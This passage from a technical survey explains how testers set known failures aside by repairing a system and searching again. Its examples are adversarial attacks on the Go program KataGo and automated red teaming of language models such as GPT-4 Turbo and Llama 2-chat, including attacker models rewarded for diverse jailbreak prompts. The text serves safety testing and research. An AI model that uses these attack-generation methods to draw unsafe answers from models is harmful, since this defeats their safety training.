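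The reduced tests may also keep events that the failure does not need, because the algorithm cuts only from the beginning of a run. Valle, Ali and Arrieta do not claim even local minimality. On each rover track, ten reductions with the same algorithm gave ten different lengths. An exclusion region based on one of these results could be too narrow. The tester can repeat the reduction and use the shortest result that passes validation, but each attempt on the rover takes several hours.

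## Setting failures aside by repairing the system: Go programs and language models

An engineer can also set a known failure aside by repairing the system and running the same search again. This requires no exclusion region or distance measure, because the inputs that failed before now pass. In the toy system, a repair that made every input between 1 and 3 pass would leave B as the only failure region, and an ordinary search would return $x=8$.

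However, a repair may be incomplete. If it fixed only the inputs between 1.5 and 2.5, the rest of A would still have robustness values close to −0.5, lower than any in B, so the search would return to A. A repair may also cause new failures. If it made $x=5$ fail, the search could report a failure that the original system does not have.

### A patch that exposed a worse failure

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go and plays far better than any human. It learns by playing against itself, and before each move it searches ahead through a set number of positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses without learning to play well, and amateurs can beat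 the adversary.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that lets KataGo pass only when passing cannot change the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it.

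The same training method then produced an adversary with a different trick. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. This adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched program, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. Wang and colleagues had demonstrated the passing trick only against KataGo with little or no search, so repairing the first failure led them to a much more serious one.

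The ring weakness existed before the patch. The same adversary won 72% of its games against the unpatched program, which was searching ten million positions per move. The patch only kept the search for weaknesses from returning to the passing trick.

### Three defences against the ring attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the ring weakness. They examined three defences.

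For the first defence, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions containing rings, beginning in December 2022, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The second defence used nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's network type was responsible for its vulnerability.

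They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Search for an adversary started from | Adversary's wins | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | early adversary without the ring attack | 91% | new |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring adversary | 65% | ring |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | ring adversary | 75% | ring |
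| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | ring adversary | 59% | ring |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | ring adversary | 91% | ring |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | early adversary without the ring attack | 81% | ring |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | ring adversary | 78% | ring |

More search helped the defended programs but did not always protect them. KataGo's May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Training the adversaries against KataGo took between 5% and 26% of the computation used to train the program they beat.

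Rerunning only the old attacks would have made KataGo look much less vulnerable than it was. In February 2024, its developer added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December version. By May, one adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the other's from 65% to 3%. But the new adversary in the third row of the table won 75% of its games after further training equivalent to 293 days on one graphics processor.

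An unsuccessful new search also doesn't show that the system has no failures left. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly, so KataGo appeared to have become robust. The final adversary then beat the KataGo versions from all of those rounds. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

### Variants, new failures and side effects

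Six of the seven adversaries in the table won with a ring. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a human player can defend against all of them in much the same way. The seventh adversary exploited the only new type of failure. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. The adversary uses the delay to revive a group that had been as good as captured.

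These results may exaggerate how dominant the ring failure is, because five of the seven searches started from an adversary that already used it. Of the two that started from an earlier version that did not use it, one found the gift and the other found another ring. Starting from a known failure is a quick way to check a repair, but a tester looking for a new type of failure should also start some searches elsewhere.

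The ring variants also make it harder to infer a failure's cause from its repair. Training on some rings left KataGo vulnerable to others that look almost the same to a human, so the training may have fixed the examples without fixing the cause. A separately trained program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, had the same weakness, which supports this explanation. It lost 2.5% of its games against the original ring adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues think learning from self-play is a likely cause.

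Most of the later failures do not seem to be side effects of the repairs. The adversary trained against the May 2024 program also beat older versions. At 65,536 positions per move, it won 35% of its games against the December program, while the adversary trained against that program won 27%. In the nine-round experiment, each new adversary could also beat earlier versions of KataGo.

The gift failure is harder to classify, but older versions of KataGo probably had the weakness too. KataGo's developer found that they also misjudged positions from the gift adversary's games. The adversary did worse against some other versions, probably because it could not steer them into those positions rather than because the weakness was recent. To find out whether a repair caused a failure, a tester should therefore start the original system from the critical moment as well as replay the whole test on it.

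The nine rounds of training also made KataGo weaker. The original program won 66% of its games against the final version when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

### Language models: rewarding a different attempt

Developers of language models also search for failures, repair them and search again. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether each answer is unsafe. An attacker that learns only from successes soon repeats itself. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding the attacker for variety, keeping an archive of prompts sorted by category, and repeatedly repairing the target.

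Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, used the first approach. Their attacker makes several attempts in a row, sees its earlier ones and earns more for a new attempt that differs from them:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1-\max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}(p_t,p_T)$$

Here $p_T$ is the new prompt, $p_t$ is an earlier one, and the similarity compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the most similar earlier attempt counts, which avoids the weakness of the average distance used for the pedestrian crossing. The attacker's total reward multiplies this term by the success of the attack, so a failed attack gets little reward no matter how unusual it is.

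Two prompts can ask for different things but use the same trick. Another version of the reward therefore removes the part of each embedding that reflects the attacker's goal and compares the rest, which Beutel and colleagues call the style. They also penalised long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise seem more diverse by adding arbitrary text. The table shows their results for attacks on GPT-4 Turbo.

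| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded only for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also penalised for similarity to earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Given varied goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
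| The same, but comparing only style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The reward made the attacks more varied but somewhat less successful, although the results differed considerably between training runs. It had less effect on the variety of harms. Each attack had an assigned goal, but only 3% of the attacks by the last two attackers achieved it. Their other successful attacks produced a different unsafe answer.

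The attacker also compares each new attempt only with others in the same sequence, which has five attempts in training and ten in testing, so separate sequences can find the same failure. Comparing attempts with a longer history has its own problems. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on the history of attacks help at first but lose their effect as training continues. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a penalty for similarity to a fixed set of reference attacks slightly reduced success on familiar tasks and increased it on unfamiliar ones, but training collapsed with some settings.

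### Filling a grid of categories

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the quality diversity approach to prompts. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The program takes a prompt from one cell, rewrites it for another and keeps the new prompt if the judge finds that it draws a more unsafe answer from the target than the prompt already there. It favours cells with weak prompts, so it runs fewer tests on combinations that already work. After 2,000 rounds, 92% of the prompts in the archive produced unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model with safety training.

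One effective prompt can fill several cells with only small changes, so a full archive may contain fewer than 100 different failures. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to that of the prompt it came from. Without this filter, success rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts' wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79.

Conversely, one cell may contain several distinct failures, but the archive keeps only one. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps every prompt that meets a quality threshold. Neither design can set aside a failure that the chosen categories do not describe, such as a weakness that depends on the prompt's language.

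Samvelyan and colleagues also repaired the target by training it to refuse 1,200 prompts from 12 archives. They then tested it on 300 prompts from three other archives, and the success rate of these 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the program searched the repaired model from the beginning, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The 300 test prompts came from searches of the unrepaired model, so they could not show what a search that adapts to the repaired model would find.

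### Repairing the target during the search

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) made repair part of the search. Their attacker is meant to sample successful prompts in proportion to their reward, much like the generative models that sample a whole set of failures, but in practice it concentrated on a few easy types of attack. So they regularly paused the search to train the target to refuse all the prompts that had succeeded so far. They also reset the attacker to its initial state so that it would not keep returning to attacks that no longer worked.

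To measure the benefit, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the target on prompts from the ordinary attacker and another on prompts from the new method. The new method's prompts then succeeded against the first copy 31.28% of the time, while the ordinary attacker's prompts succeeded against the second 0.07% of the time. This gap of 31 percentage points is large, but the improvement of more than 400 times that Yun and colleagues report exaggerates it, because they divide by a number close to zero. The repairs added about 6% to the training time, and diversity stopped rising after five rounds.

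Yun and colleagues also found that embeddings can overstate diversity. Prompts from the ordinary attacker had quite different embeddings but mostly belonged to the same category of harm. They therefore compared categories of harm as well, and their method scored higher on that measure.

Repeated repairs do not always keep the attacks varied. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker and a target together and reported that the attacks became less diverse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this in three runs, each with 24 updates of the attacker and 12 of the target. The average distance between attacks with the same goal fell to 61–63% of its starting value. The attacks also grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks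 of similar length, 68–72% of the diversity remained. The share of goals for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to 58–85%.

A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared a target that received repairs with one that did not. After 12 attacker updates, the attacks had kept 89% of their diversity against the repaired target and 50% against the unchanged one. Tava concludes that repairs delay the loss of diversity but do not prevent it. Each target had only one run, so the size of the delay is uncertain. In the three earlier runs, all with repairs, diversity had fallen below 75% at least once by the 12th update.

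The repairs may have been too weak to make the attacker try other types of attack. Each repair used at most 64 successful attacks, and the attacker kept everything it had learned. Even right after a repair, attacks that resembled earlier successes worked more often than others. Across the experiment, this advantage was 10 to 15 percentage points, so repeating a known type of attack was still worthwhile. Yun and colleagues trained the target on every success so far and reset the attacker, which may explain why their attacks became more diverse. The two studies also used different models, rewards and measures of diversity, so it isn't yet clear which differences mattered.

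A repair that is too strong can also stop the search, because the attacker has no successes to learn from if the target refuses nearly everything. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker in advance partly to prevent this.

### When to repair and when to exclude

Repair has an advantage when nobody can describe the known failure precisely. In a car test with ten throttle and brake values, a ball or a box can mark off the known failure, but it would be hard to write a condition that covers every dangerous ring on a Go board or every rewording of a prompt. Training can generalise from examples without such a condition, although the Go results show that it may not generalise far enough.

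Repairing a weakness also shows whether engineers know how to remove it, while excluding it from the search does not. Checking the repair requires a new search, since both KataGo and Llama 2-chat resisted nearly all the old attacks but still failed against new ones. This can require a lot of computation. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

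The main advantage of exclusion is that it leaves the system unchanged, so every failure the search finds belongs to the system the tester set out to examine. After a repair, this is no longer certain. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining the network reduced successful attacks on its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a weakness at another point, which may have existed before the retraining or been created by it. Running the new attacks on the original network would help to show which.

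The same check works for any repaired system if the tester has kept a copy of the original. A failure that occurs in both versions was there before the repair, while one that occurs only in the repaired version is probably a side effect of the repair, and the engineer should fix it before releasing that version. If results vary between runs, the tester has to compare failure rates instead of single runs. Tava's first study provides this kind of evidence, because it measured success against the original target throughout, and attacks that the attacker had learned against repaired versions also worked on the original.

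A repair can also be too broad, just as an exclusion region can be too large, and remove failures by making the system less useful. For example, a language model that refuses every request gives no unsafe answers. Tava therefore checked how often the repaired target refused harmless requests, and found that the rate rose by at most 3.6 percentage points. Samvelyan and colleagues found only small changes in their target's general abilities and helpfulness.

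To find several distinct failures of one system, the tester can repair a copy, search the copy and run each new failure on the original. The repair then only has to redirect the search, so a crude rule like the one for passing in KataGo may be enough. Yun and colleagues similarly use the repaired versions to collect prompts, then combine the prompts from every round for the final safety training, so that the result does not depend only on a chain of earlier repairs.
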